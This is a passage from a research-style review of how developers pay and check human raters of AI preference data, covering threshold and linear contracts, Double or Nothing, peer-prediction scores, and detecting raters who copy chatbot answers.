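The same theory implies that the quality of the checks can matter more than the shape of the contract. Suppose developers can check raters only by repeating comparisons, and careful raters make the same choice again only 68% of the time, as participants did in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Each repeat then reveals little about effort, and a linear contract would need nearly 290 repeats to keep the rater's risk as low as it would be with ten gold questions.

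### When effort has only a few levels

The ranking reverses if raters can choose only among a few levels of effort. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023), in *Monitoring with Rich Data*, prove that the shortfall of a threshold contract then shrinks exponentially, so each additional block of checks cuts it by roughly the same percentage. No other contract shrinks it faster, and linear contracts do much worse.

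In the batch example, suppose that a rater must either be careful throughout or click at random throughout. With 100 gold questions, the developer could set the pass mark at 70. A careful rater would practically never fail, and a random clicker would pass about once in 25,000 attempts, so a bonus of just over $80 would be enough. A rater could still profit under this contract by guessing on a tenth of the items, but the assumption rules that out.

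According to Frick and colleagues, the rate depends on whichever less demanding level of effort is hardest to tell apart from the desired one. They also find that the pass mark should be as lenient as possible while still making care worthwhile. The developer can compensate for a careless rater occasionally passing with a slightly larger bonus, but a careful rater sometimes failing makes the pay riskier, which is the larger problem when data is plentiful. They cite a survey of firms that paid bonuses, in which the most common practice was to award them to between 75% and 100% of workers.

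Liu and colleagues object that quality is naturally continuous. A developer could treat diligence as if it came in steps, but the best level might fall between two of them, so the contract would approach a worse target more quickly. The objection seems right for batches of short comparisons, since a rater can guess on any number of the 60 items. Frick and colleagues' result may fit a single long task better. A rater with a 40-page lease might read it, skim it or not open it, and those choices could leave clearly different traces.

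### The practical case against thresholds

In his lecture slides *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk*, Ipeirotis reached a similar conclusion from experience with online workers. He argued that thresholds give good workers no reason to do better than the pass mark and cause employers to dismiss useful workers who fall just below it.

He proposed paying the full price for work that meets the required standard and a reduced price for work below it. The reduction would depend on how many such workers it takes to reach the standard together. For example, if three people each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. An employer that wanted 90% accuracy might therefore pay each of them about a third of what it would pay one person who reached 90% alone.

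Paying for quality in this way makes the choice of measure more important, because a bad measure affects everyone's pay, not just the pay of people near the pass mark. Ipeirotis describes a project in which people sorted websites into four classes, from suitable for everyone to pornographic. About 85% of the sites were suitable for everyone, so a spammer who put every site in that class had an error rate of only 15%. The chief executive of the company that wanted the labels was much stricter than the agreed standard and had an error rate of 73%.

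Paying by error rate would have rewarded the spammer, whose labels carried no information because they were the same for every site. The executive's errors were predictable enough to correct, since every site he put in the second-mildest class belonged in the mildest. Ipeirotis proposed first using each person's usual errors to estimate the true class, then scoring people by how much uncertainty their labels leave. The method needs known or inferred right answers, so it suits factual judgments better than questions of taste.

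### Double or nothing

The contracts above require an answer to every question, so a rater who is unsure has to guess. *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) lets raters skip questions instead. Its payment rule is meant to make raters answer only when their confidence is above a cut-off the developer chooses.

The rater starts with a small sum. Each right answer to a gold question multiplies it by 1 divided by the cut-off, a skipped gold question leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong answer reduces it to the minimum payment, which may be zero. With a cut-off of 75%, the multiplier is 4/3, so a rater who starts with $1 and gets three gold questions right receives $1 × (4/3)³, or $2.37. With a cut-off of 50%, each right answer doubles the pay, which gives the method its name.

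Answering a gold question multiplies the rater's expected pay by

confidence in the answer ÷ cut-off.

For a rater who is 80% sure, this is 0.80 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.07, so answering pays better than skipping. For a rater who is 70% sure, it is about 0.93, so skipping pays better. The rater doesn't know which questions are gold, so the same reasoning applies to all of them.

Shah and Zhou prove that this is the only rule that encourages the right choice about skipping and also gives the minimum to someone whose attempted gold answers are all wrong. The second condition seems mild, but together the two exclude any gentler rule, such as one that forgives one mistake among many right answers.

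The proof shows why it can't. At exactly the cut-off, answering and skipping must be equally attractive, so

cut-off × pay if right + (1 − cut-off) × pay if wrong = pay if skipped.

Suppose the minimum payment is zero, and a rater gets one gold question wrong and skips the rest. All the attempted answers are wrong, so the pay is zero. Now suppose the rater answers one of the skipped questions. The equation requires the weighted average of the two possible payments to remain zero. Neither payment can be negative, so both must be zero, even if the second answer is right. The same reasoning applies to each further question, so no number of right answers can make up for the mistake.

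The rule also pays spammers less than any other rule that encourages honest skipping. An additive rule, for example, could pay a fixed amount for each right gold answer and three-quarters of that amount for each skip. With three yes-or-no gold questions and a maximum of $2.37, a random clicker would average $1.19 under the additive rule and $0.30 under the multiplicative one. Someone who skipped everything would get $1.78 and $1, respectively. That last payment is unavoidable, since a rule that paid nothing for skipping everything could not make unsure workers skip, as Shah and Zhou prove.

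However, a rater who makes one honest mistake loses everything above the minimum. For a rater who answers every question, the rule is the same as a threshold contract that requires a perfect score. With ten gold questions, a careful rater fails that test about 40% of the time. If a mistake leaves the rater with nothing, the developer would have to offer $167 for a perfect score to pay this rater $100 on average. Using fewer gold questions reduces this risk but also makes guessing more attractive.

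Shah and Zhou also offer a version in which raters mark their answers with one of several levels of confidence. A wrong answer cancels all the pay only if the rater marked it with the highest level. At lower levels, it cancels only part of the pay. This protects raters who know when they might be wrong, but raters who are confident and unlucky can still lose all their pay.

The researchers tested both versions on Mechanical Turk in nine tasks, ranging from labelling images to transcribing speech. In each task, 35 people worked under each version and another 35 earned a fixed amount per right answer with no option to skip. People who could skip made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, at similar or lower total cost. In the five multiple-choice tasks, majority votes also usually had fewer errors when people could skip, often half as many or fewer. But the researchers introduced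 the skip button and the new pay rule together, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from the pay rule.

The option to skip is also less useful for preference labels. The rule requires questions with definite answers, and raters who follow it will skip many of the close comparisons, where careful labels are most valuable. But the skips show which items are hard, so the developer could send those to experts. The theory also takes the rater's confidence as given, so it covers how to make raters report their doubts honestly but not how hard they will work to resolve them.

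### What the models assume about raters

These calculations assume that raters know how each level of care affects their pay. In practice, they seldom know how many gold questions there are, and developers have reason not to tell them. Raters may also misjudge their own accuracy. With a pass mark of eight, a rater who believes that careful work gets 99% of questions right expects guessing on a tenth of the items to lower the chance of passing by less than two percentage points. Deterring this rater from guessing would take a bonus of about $450, instead of $159.

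Raters also can't be sure that an employer will accept their work, and a bonus target can reduce that uncertainty. Ho and colleagues point out that an employer on Mechanical Turk has to accept a piece of work before paying a bonus on it. People who reach the target can therefore assume that their base pay is safe, which may make the target more motivating than the bonus alone.

In the models, people also respond to small differences in pay. The rater who guesses on seven items to exploit a $100 bonus gains only about $3 over five hours. Many people would not work that out or would not bother. Shah and Zhou say they would not expect their results to change much if they altered the promised amounts moderately, because people who see a pay rule for only a few minutes can't fully understand it. They expect the exact incentives to matter once a rule has been in use long enough for people to look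 for and share ways to exploit it.

If raters ignore small differences, linear contracts lose some of their advantage. At $20 per right gold answer, guessing on a tenth of the items costs the rater $9 on average and saves $8. That $1 difference may not influence anyone, whereas a pass mark gives raters a clear target. A developer could combine the two, for instance by paying bonuses at several levels of quality.

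Raters' dislike of risk may also matter less than the theory suggests. Shah and Zhou argue that people who do dozens of small tasks a day can treat their average pay as almost certain. The same is partly true of longer work. Over 20 five-hour batches worth $2,000 in total, the spread in a careful rater's total pay would be about $110 with the threshold contract for ten gold questions and about $55 with the linear one. The difference matters more to a rater who may get only one batch.

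Some contracts require penalties. The linear contract above subtracts $69, so a rater with three or fewer right answers would owe money. A careful rater would almost never do so badly, and the developer could pay nothing instead of charging a penalty, and raise the rate per right answer slightly. Shah and Zhou set their minimum payment at zero because crowdsourcing platforms did not allow employers to fine workers. Frick and colleagues find that when pay cannot fall low enough, threshold contracts still shrink the shortfall as fast as any contract can if workers choose among a few levels of effort. But the shortfall shrinks more slowly than it would without that limit on pay, because workers earn more than they need to accept the job.

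Paying nothing for a failed batch may be unlawful. In the United States, for example, federal minimum-wage law covers employees but not genuine independent contractors, so the same pay rule could be legal for a contractor but illegal for an employee. A developer can reduce this risk by guaranteeing a base wage and making only the bonus depend on quality, although this limits how much raters can lose by being careless.

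Raters may also resent a rule that is lawful. Ipeirotis reports that when workers saw their scores, some sent furious messages insisting that all their answers were right, and one with a score of 92% wanted to know how to reach 100%. He then tried penalties that workers would not recognise. The system added delays or fake loading errors after bad answers and offered more varied work after good ones. Many spammers left quickly and 15% began to submit good work, but the method deceived workers about why their screens were slow.

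## Scoring raters against one another when there is no right answer

Performance pay requires a measure of quality, but the developer has no answer key for most preference labels. If two raters label the same comparison independently, the developer can pay each of them according to how their answers relate. This is called peer scoring, or peer prediction in the literature. It requires no gold questions, and the labels it uses can also go into the training data. But it only works when raters label some of the same comparisons, and most preference datasets lack this overlap.

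### Paying for agreement

The simplest scheme pays both raters whenever their labels match. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, cite the ESP game, an early online game for labeling images, as an example.

Paying raters for agreement can reward careless work more than careful work. Two raters who always answer "A" agree on every item and earn the maximum without reading anything, while two careful raters who agree on 80% of items earn less. Always answering "A" is also an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by changing alone, because a rater who starts reading while the others keep answering "A" only loses matches. Raters don't need to coordinate when one answer is much more common than the rest. If 5% of messages are toxic, a rater can match careful colleagues about 95% of the time by marking every message "not toxic".

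Paying raters for agreement also discourages honest minority reports. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposed one of the first fixes, and its 2004 draft uses product reviews to illustrate the problem. In the example, a product is equally likely to be good or poor. Buyers have a good experience 85% of the time with a good product and 45% of the time with a poor one. A buyer who has a bad experience should conclude that the product is probably poor, but the next buyer still has a 54% chance of a good experience. A buyer who is paid for matching the next review can therefore expect to earn more by falsely reporting a good experience.

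### Scoring predictions instead of matches

Miller and colleagues fix the problem by turning each report into a forecast of another person's report and paying for the forecast's accuracy. In the example, a report of "bad" becomes a forecast that the next review has a 54% chance of being good, and a report of "good" becomes a forecast of 71%. The buyer who had the bad experience does best with the 54% forecast, and gets it by reporting honestly. One common rule scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Under this rule, the buyer earns −0.69 on average by reporting honestly and −0.75 by lying. The developer can add a constant to make the payments positive.

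This scheme requires the developer to know all these probabilities in advance. It also does not remove the lazy equilibrium. If every buyer reports "good" without trying the product, each scores −0.34, while honest buyers average −0.63.

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removed the need for advance knowledge by having each person answer the question and also predict how many others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted. Suppose people predict on average that 20% of the group will prefer the dry wedding toast, and 30% do. Those who chose the dry toast score well even though they are in the minority. People who hold a view usually expect it to be more common than the rest of the group does, so each person can expect the group to underestimate how many share their view. A separate part of the score rewards accurate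 predictions.

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes experiments in which people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items did not exist. The scoring heavily penalised claims to recognise invented items, and paying people by their scores made their answers more truthful. This is good evidence about honesty but weaker evidence about diligence, because recognising a name takes little effort. Shaw and colleagues came closer to testing diligence when they found, in earlier work, that truth-serum pay made online workers more accurate.

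The truth serum is hard to use for labelling. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, point out that its guarantee depends on having a very large number of people answer each question, while a developer can usually afford only a few labels per item. A later version works with small groups, but raters who always give the same answer earn the maximum reward. Raters must also estimate percentages for every item, which takes time, and Shnayder and colleagues note that people do this badly.

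### Subtracting the agreement expected anyway

Dasgupta and Ghosh treated effort as something raters choose, whereas earlier schemes had mostly assumed that people already held an opinion and only had to report it. On a single item, nobody can distinguish two careful raters who agree from two who always press "A". Over many items the difference shows, because raters who ignore the items agree just as often on different items as on the same one. The score is therefore

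share of matches on the same item − share of matches on different items.

To calculate the score, the developer adds 1 point if the two raters' labels match on an item they both labelled. It then compares one rater's label on a second item with the other rater's label on a third, and subtracts 1 point if those match. The raters don't know which items will be used for which comparison. The table shows average scores per item when careful raters choose "A" and "B" equally often.

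| Pair of raters | Matches on the same item | Matches on different items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 80% | 50% | 0.3 |
| One careful, one clicking at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Both always answer "A" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Both copy the same AI | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that, for questions with two possible answers, careful, honest work is an equilibrium under this rule and no other equilibrium pays raters more. They assume that raters have no shared cue, such as the AI in the last row.

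Exact matching works less well with more than two answers. If raters can label an animal "ape" or "monkey", one rater's "ape" makes another's "monkey" more likely, but exact matching counts the two as a disagreement. On a five-point scale, raters could gain by reporting 1 whenever they think an essay deserves 1 or 2. Shnayder and colleagues' correlated agreement fixes this by finding which pairs of answers occur together more often on the same item than on different items. It counts each such pair as a match, so a 1 can match a 2.

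Researchers examined 325,523 grades that students in 17 online courses gave one another. The condition that makes exact matching safe held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and none of those with more. For a choice between "A" and "B", the two rules are normally the same.

In the earlier batch of 60 comparisons, two careful raters would each earn 18 points on average and a random clicker would earn none. The careful rater gives up $80 worth of time, so each point must be worth at least $4.44. With $20 of base pay, careful raters would then average $100, as they did with gold questions. Their pay would typically vary by about $22, or about $14 if the developer averaged over many pairs of different items instead of drawing one at random. The figure was $12 for a linear contract with ten gold questions. Scoring 60 labels against a peer is therefore roughly as effective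 as using ten gold questions, and nobody has to decide the right answers.

However, a rater's score depends on how careful the other raters are. If the peer flips a coin on half of the items, a careful rater's average score falls from 0.3 to 0.15, and the developer would have to pay twice as much per point to make careful work worthwhile.

### Cheap signals

In the table, raters who copy an AI score higher than careful raters because their answers vary from item to item, as careful answers do, and match one another perfectly. Using the AI's answer takes almost no effort, and many raters can use the same one.

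Whether raters score higher by copying the AI's answers depends on how many others do the same. Suppose the AI agrees with careful raters 70% of the time. A copier then scores 0.2 when paired with a careful rater and 0.5 when paired with another copier. A careful rater scores 0.3 when paired with another careful rater and 0.2 when paired with a copier. Once more than a quarter of the raters copy, copying earns the higher average score, in addition to saving time.

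Even before chatbots, raters could rely on signals that take little effort to observe. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) considers students who grade one another's essays. The students could base their grades solely on length, formatting and grammatical mistakes, which they can see at a glance.

Gao and colleagues prove that no peer-scoring scheme can guarantee that raters do better by working carefully than by following an easy cue, unless the developer knows in advance how careful answers are distributed. Whatever pattern of answers a scheme rewards when it comes from careful work, an easy cue could produce the same pattern, and raters who followed the cue would earn the same money with less effort. The proof shows that every scheme fails in some setting, but careful work can still be raters' best option if the available cues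 are weak or raters notice different ones.

### Discounting what an AI could have supplied

Developers can find out what a popular AI would answer by running it themselves. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, use this to repair correlated agreement. The developer has an AI label the items and, when subtracting the matches on different items, compares only items that the AI labeled the same way.

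If the AI chose "A" on two items, raters who copied it answered "A" on both, so their matches on different items rise to 100% and cancel their matches on the same item. If we still assume that the AI agrees with each careful rater 70% of the time, then among items where the AI chose "A", two careful raters will match on different items 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

| Pair of raters | Matches on the same item | Matches on different items with the same AI answer | Score |
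|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 80% | 58% | 0.22 |
| One careful, one copying the AI | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Both copy the AI | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Careful raters now earn points only for agreement with one another that the AI's answers don't account for, so the method becomes more expensive as the AI gets better at predicting their answers. If the AI agreed with each careful rater 85% of the time, their score would fall to about 0.055, and the developer would have to pay about $24 per point, instead of $6, to make careful work worthwhile. Zhang and colleagues intend the method for tasks where human judgment is the standard, and warn that it could reward the wrong correlations if AI greatly surpasses people.

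The table also assumes that the copiers and the developer get identical answers. But a model can answer differently each time, and raters may use a different model from the developer's. Zhang and colleagues therefore analyse two assumptions. The strict one is that the developer's AI labels account for nearly all of the connection between different raters' AI answers, and between those answers and the truth. If this holds, every form of cheating is unprofitable, to within a small error. The weaker assumption is that, after accounting for the developer's AI labels, two careful raters' answers have more in common than two copiers' answers do, or than a copier's and a careful rater's do. This is enough to deter simple cheating, in which a rater judges some items carefully and copies or guesses on the rest.

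They tested both assumptions on two datasets. In one, online workers had judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic. The other was MultiPref, the preference data on which experts often disagreed. Five models supplied the AI labels: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and small versions of Gemma, Phi and Mistral. The strict assumption failed, because a model's answers remained correlated with one another and with people's answers after the adjustment. The weaker one held whenever the developer used the same model as the rater, except with GPT-4 on the preference data. There, two copiers' answers had more in common, beyond what the developer's labels accounted for, than two human raters' answers did (0.256 against 0.225 on the paper's measure). So in the test closest to ordinary preference labelling, raters would still score better by all copying GPT-4, the strongest of the five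 models, than by all doing the work themselves.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the score could detect cheats. They replaced some raters with simulated cheats, of whom up to a fifth of all raters copied, up to a fifth clicked at random, and up to a fifth nearly always gave the most common answer. The table shows how often a real rater in the preference data scored above a simulated cheat, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The error model estimates each person's usual mistakes, as in the method Ipeirotis proposed.

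| Model that copiers used | Simple agreement | Correlated agreement | Error model | Zhang and colleagues' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Mistral | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Gemma | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Phi | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The new score was clearly best against GPT-4, and the error model did at least as well against the four weaker models. On the comments, the new score was best or joint best in 13 of 15 combinations of question and model. It was also more dependable. When the preference data included GPT-4 copiers, it scored 0.77 or lower in the least favourable tenth of mixtures, while the other methods fell to 0.45 or below, which is worse than chance.

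These results concern catching a minority of cheats. Copiers made up at most a fifth of the workforce, so the score mostly compared them with other kinds of rater. That is probably why it could detect GPT-4 copiers, even though two of them scored against each other would outscore two careful raters. Nobody was paid by the score, so the tests can't show whether it makes people more careful. The researchers also treated all the original labels as careful, though some of the raters who wrote them may have been cheating. All five models are old or small by current standards.

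The developer doesn't need an AI label for every item. AI labels for half of them were enough to beat ordinary correlated agreement in all but one combination of dataset and model. If the developer doesn't know which AI the raters use, Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating each rater's score with every likely model and keeping the lowest. A careful rater should score well with every model, while a copier should score badly with at least one.

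The method can't exclude raters who combine their own judgment with the AI's on the same item. For example, a rater might read a comment carefully, consult an AI, and answer "toxic" if either judgment is "toxic". Zhang and colleagues consider this unrealistic, since the rater has already done the work. But it seems natural for a rater to do a milder version of this, looking at the AI's verdict first and overruling it only when it seems clearly wrong.

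The score can also underpay diligent raters who use AI well. A rater who checks the AI's reasoning on every item and always finds it right submits the same labels as one who just copies the AI, and so scores 0. Zhang and colleagues leave it to future work to distinguish useful collaboration from cheating.

### What peer scoring takes for granted

Most of these schemes assume that careful raters are broadly similar. Shnayder and colleagues allow for some differences, but a careful rater with unusual tastes can still score poorly. One who agrees with other careful raters on 55% of comparisons scores 0.05, the same as someone with ordinary tastes who flips a coin on five items out of six. One who agrees with them only 30% of the time scores −0.2, less than a random clicker, and could score 0.2 by reporting the opposite of every preference.

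Prelec's guarantee only partly helps raters with minority views. Under the truth serum, they can expect to score better by telling the truth than by lying, but they may still score lower than the majority. A developer who wants to keep unusual raters could test them with repeated items instead.

The items also have to be comparable. If careful people split 90 to 10 on a comparison, two of them agree 82% of the time, which is worth 0.32 points. If they split 60 to 40, two of them agree 52% of the time, which is worth 0.02 points. A rater who can tell which comparisons are close earns 16 times as much by being careful on a clear one, even though the close one probably takes longer. Random assignment gives raters the same share of close comparisons on average, but being careful on those comparisons still earns them very little.

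Batches that mix visibly different types of items cause another problem. Suppose half the questions in a batch are about cooking, nearly all harmless, and half are about weapons, most of them harmful. Raters who judge harm by topic alone will agree on every item but on only half of the pairs of different items, so they score 0.5, like the AI copiers. Comparing different items only within the same topic removes this advantage.

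The same correction works for any shortcut the developer can measure. If some raters always choose the longer response, the developer can group the comparisons by which response is longer, and those raters' scores fall to 0. But the developer has to think of the cue first, such as length, and each extra cue divides the comparisons into smaller groups. Ten cues with two values each would produce 1,024 groups, so a rater with 1,000 labels would average less than one label per group.

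Shnayder and colleagues also assume that a rater's benefit from pay rises in proportion to their score. A developer that pays a fixed bonus for scores above a pass mark may lose the guarantee that honesty is the best choice, because a strategy with a lower average score can have a better chance of passing. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) looks for scores that make honesty the best choice under any rule that pays more for a higher score. This requirement restricts the scores to a fairly simple form.

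### Whether peer scoring saves spot checks

A developer that has an expert check some of the raters' work could use peer scoring on the rest, hoping to need fewer checks. Gao and colleagues compare this combined scheme with a simpler one that pays raters for matching the expert on checked items and a flat amount on the rest. They prove that when raters share a signal that takes little effort to observe, the simpler scheme needs no more checks than the combined one. The proof assumes conditions they consider natural and covers all the general-purpose peer-scoring methods they knew of.

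Suppose care costs a rater $1.33 per item, as in the batch of 60, and matching the expert on a checked item pays $20. A careful rater matches the expert 90% of the time, and a rater who follows an irrelevant cue matches 50% of the time, so care raises expected pay on a checked item by $8. If the other items pay a flat rate, care becomes worthwhile when the developer checks one item in six (17%).

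Now suppose the developer pays $4.44 per point of peer score on the unchecked items. If all the raters follow the same cue, each scores 0.5 and earns $2.22 per unchecked item. A rater who switches to careful work stops matching the others and loses this money. The developer would have to check 35% of items to make switching worthwhile for one rater, and 25% to make the whole group better off working carefully. Peer scoring rewards people for doing what the group does, so when the group is careless, the expert checks have to make up for the lost peer pay as well as the extra effort.

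Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They calculate what share of items a developer would have to check against the true answers to motivate raters as cheaply as peer scoring does. They simulated 50 raters who each labelled 50 items, with five raters per item and four possible answers, and paid raters according to how many others they outscored. At a moderate level of effort, correlated agreement motivated raters as cheaply as checking slightly less than half of all items would, and simple agreement was equivalent to checking more than 60%.

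These simulations assume that raters honestly report what they see and that less effort makes their answers more random. No simulated rater can always answer "A" or follow a shared cue, which may be why simple agreement does better than the more elaborate rule meant to stop this. Gao and colleagues minimise the number of checks and ignore the size of the payments, which suits grades or points better than wages. The two results differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about what careless raters do. If careless raters click at random, peer scoring can replace many expensive checks. But if they can all consult similar AIs, Gao and colleagues' assumption is more realistic, and the developer should not count on peer scores to reduce checking. Peer scores might still help the developer choose which work to check, and Gao and colleagues suggest studying checks that depend on the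 raters' reports.

### Evidence from real use

Most of the evidence for peer scoring comes from proofs and simulations. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) ran the first controlled online experiment on such a scheme. Participants played a repeated game with one another in real time and settled on answers that carried no information. Faltings and colleagues found no such problem in another experiment the same year. Shnayder and colleagues note that this second experiment offered many possible answers, which made it harder for people to converge on one.

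Lehmann (2024) reviewed more than 25 methods for eliciting honest answers when nobody can verify them. The evidence that these methods make people more truthful was limited and generally weak, and most were too complicated to explain to participants. Raters who don't understand a scoring rule may learn from one another only that it pays well to all give the same answers. Lehmann suggests that simple, intuitive methods would be easier to test and use.

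Large online courses were one of the main intended uses of peer scoring, but Shnayder and colleagues knew of no systematic study of it there. The simpler alternative has a longer record in teaching. Gao and colleagues describe a peer-grading system that rewarded students for agreeing with teaching assistants on essays the assistants had checked, and gave a fixed reward for the rest. They report that the system, which two of them had helped develop, worked well over three years in a large class.

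None of these studies describes an AI developer that pays its raters by correlated agreement or a truth serum. Researchers have begun to apply peer scoring to AI models. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses it to evaluate and train language models when the right answers are not known. The method rewards answers that help predict those of other models.

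## Raters who use AI to do the rating

A chatbot can choose between two responses in seconds and give a plausible reason for its choice, so a rater who wants to avoid judging them no longer has to click at random or write gibberish. The ChatGPT-written reasoning on Scale AI's project for Google was an early example. Raters also use AI in ways that leave the judgment to them, but the rules and statistics often don't distinguish between the two kinds of use.

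### Delegating, polishing and consulting

A rater who delegates pastes the prompt and both responses into a chatbot and submits its answer. A rater who polishes decides first, then uses AI only to translate an explanation or correct its grammar. A rater who consults asks AI which response is better, or uses it to help find relevant facts, and then decides.

Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, quotes instructions for contractors who review other people's work on OpenAI projects. The instructions forbid using AI to review work or to write feedback or comments, and they explicitly ban AI translation and Grammarly, a program that corrects writing. A spokesperson for Mercor, which supplies some of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts forbid using language models "to complete projects". That wording clearly rules out having a model do the work,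 but it is less clear whether it rules out using one to correct punctuation.

Delegating the rating to AI does the most harm, because the developer pays for a person's judgment and gets a machine's. Polishing an explanation with AI can't change a preference label that the rater has already chosen, so it matters only if the developer also uses the explanation. In that case the risk is that even light AI editing can alter a text's meaning, and *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of this. Employers have a practical reason to forbid polishing anyway. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) points out that a reader can't tell whether an AI wrote an answer or only tidied it up. A ban most hurts careful raters who work in a second language. Consulting AI can make a label better or worse, depending on whether the rater notices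 the AI's mistakes.

### How often people use AI for paid online tasks

The first estimates date from the summer of 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT appeared. For *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid people on Mechanical Turk $1 to summarise the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words. Ready-made AI detectors did badly on such texts, and GPTZero recognised only six of ten ChatGPT summaries. The researchers therefore trained their own detector on summaries people had written before ChatGPT existed and on summaries they generated with ChatGPT. It put the chance of AI use above 50% for 21 of the 46 new summaries and above 98% for 15 of them, so the paper estimates that workers used AI for 33% to 46% of the summaries. The detector also classed all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything as human, which suggests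 that it rarely mislabelled human writing as AI-generated.

With so few summaries, the true share could have been anywhere from 20% to 61%. The researchers also chose a task that is laborious for people and easy for AI, so the figure is not a good guide to other kinds of work.

In July 2023 a larger team repeated the task on Prolific and estimated AI use at around 30% (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*). They then randomly assigned 720 people to nine versions of the task. Directly telling people not to use AI and showing the abstract as an image, so that they couldn't copy the text, together cut estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%. Asking them to summarise "in your own words" made little difference. Thirty-one people left clear signs of AI use, such as pasted fragments of the ChatGPT website, but only 11 of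 them admitted using it.

More recent figures vary widely by platform. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy and recorded when people copied the questions and pasted in answers. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific of using AI for at least one written answer, and 84% on Mechanical Turk. Coordinated accounts, rather than ordinary workers using chatbots, may explain part of the Mechanical Turk figure, because two-fifths of the participants there had closely related internet addresses. When the researchers asked another 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they found no sign of it, but a drop from four people to none could easily be due to chance.

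All of these estimates concern writing, but a rater's basic task is to choose. One result from the drone survey suggests that people who use AI to write may still choose answers themselves, and do it badly. The survey asked a multiple-choice question about a paragraph that participants had just read. Current chatbots all answered it correctly, but only 67% of the suspected AI users did, compared with 91% of the others.

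Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on choices and ratings in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, because they observed AI use directly. They compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used it at least weekly with those people's Prolific records, looking for chats that took place during a study and supplied part of an answer. The records covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT contributed to only 1% of them, with no detectable increase over the period, although 68% of participants had used it on at least one study. About 53% of the affected submissions included AI help with a choice, a rating or an exact answer, so this kind of help reached roughly one submission in 200. The heaviest users, 5% of the group, accounted for 64% of the affected submissions.

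Workers seem to underreport using AI. When Sehgal and colleagues surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers, 11% said they had ever used AI on a study, and the estimate was 14% with a method that hid individual answers. About 63% of those surveyed used ChatGPT weekly. Among the people whose histories the researchers saw, 68% had used it on a study. If the same was true of the weekly users in the survey, the true share would be at least 43%.

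The 1% figure is probably too low for professional raters. Sehgal and colleagues measured only ChatGPT use, while three-quarters of the participants regularly used other AI services too. They left out submissions that took more than two hours, and AI help was more likely in longer and better-paid studies. Projects that pay experts $300 an hour for tasks lasting half a day are well outside the range they studied. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed researchers instead, and 44 of the 100 who had collected written answers online had noticed AI use. But that counts researchers who noticed at least one case, so it is weak evidence of how many answers came from an AI.

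### Dismissals on OpenAI projects

Cox reported in September 2026 that several contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor said people did it "all the time" and that it was the surest way to get fired. Another source admitted to using AI and shared what they said was their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. They said they had needed "a little boost" and found no joy in the job. Mercor's spokesperson said the company invests heavily in detecting misuse and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

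The contractors who review raters' work look for repetitive wording, very fast completion, and punctuation typical of AI, such as frequent dashes. They are supposed to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue, and not to tell the rater what made them suspicious. Their instructions prohibit AI detectors, such as GPTZero, as unreliable.

The report relies on internal documents and interviews with three contractors, whom Cox did not name because they were not allowed to speak to the press. Two of the three said that people had lost work over AI use. This is good evidence that the rules exist and that vendors enforce them at least sometimes, but it doesn't show what share of contractors are caught. Some of the projects have more than ten thousand contractors, and one source's remark that "tons" had been caught could mean 1% of them or 20%. A fourth contractor, who had trained models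 for various companies, told Cox about choosing responses at random or deliberately picking the worst one, and a rater who does this can pass every check for AI use.

Vendors may also rely on monitoring. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, plaintiffs in a class-action lawsuit allege that Mercor monitors its contractors' computers and shares the data with clients. Such monitoring could show that a rater had a chatbot open, but not whether they asked it to choose a rating or just to define a word.

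### Detection and false accusations

Zhang and colleagues point out that software for recognising AI text is useless on a label of "A" or "B", because the label has no writing style. Their method instead compares raters' labels with an AI's. Written explanations give a detector some text to analyse, but usually not much. According to *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026), existing detectors are meant for long texts, and there is little research on short answers spread over several boxes. Prolific's detector screens only open-ended questions, which leaves out about half of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found.

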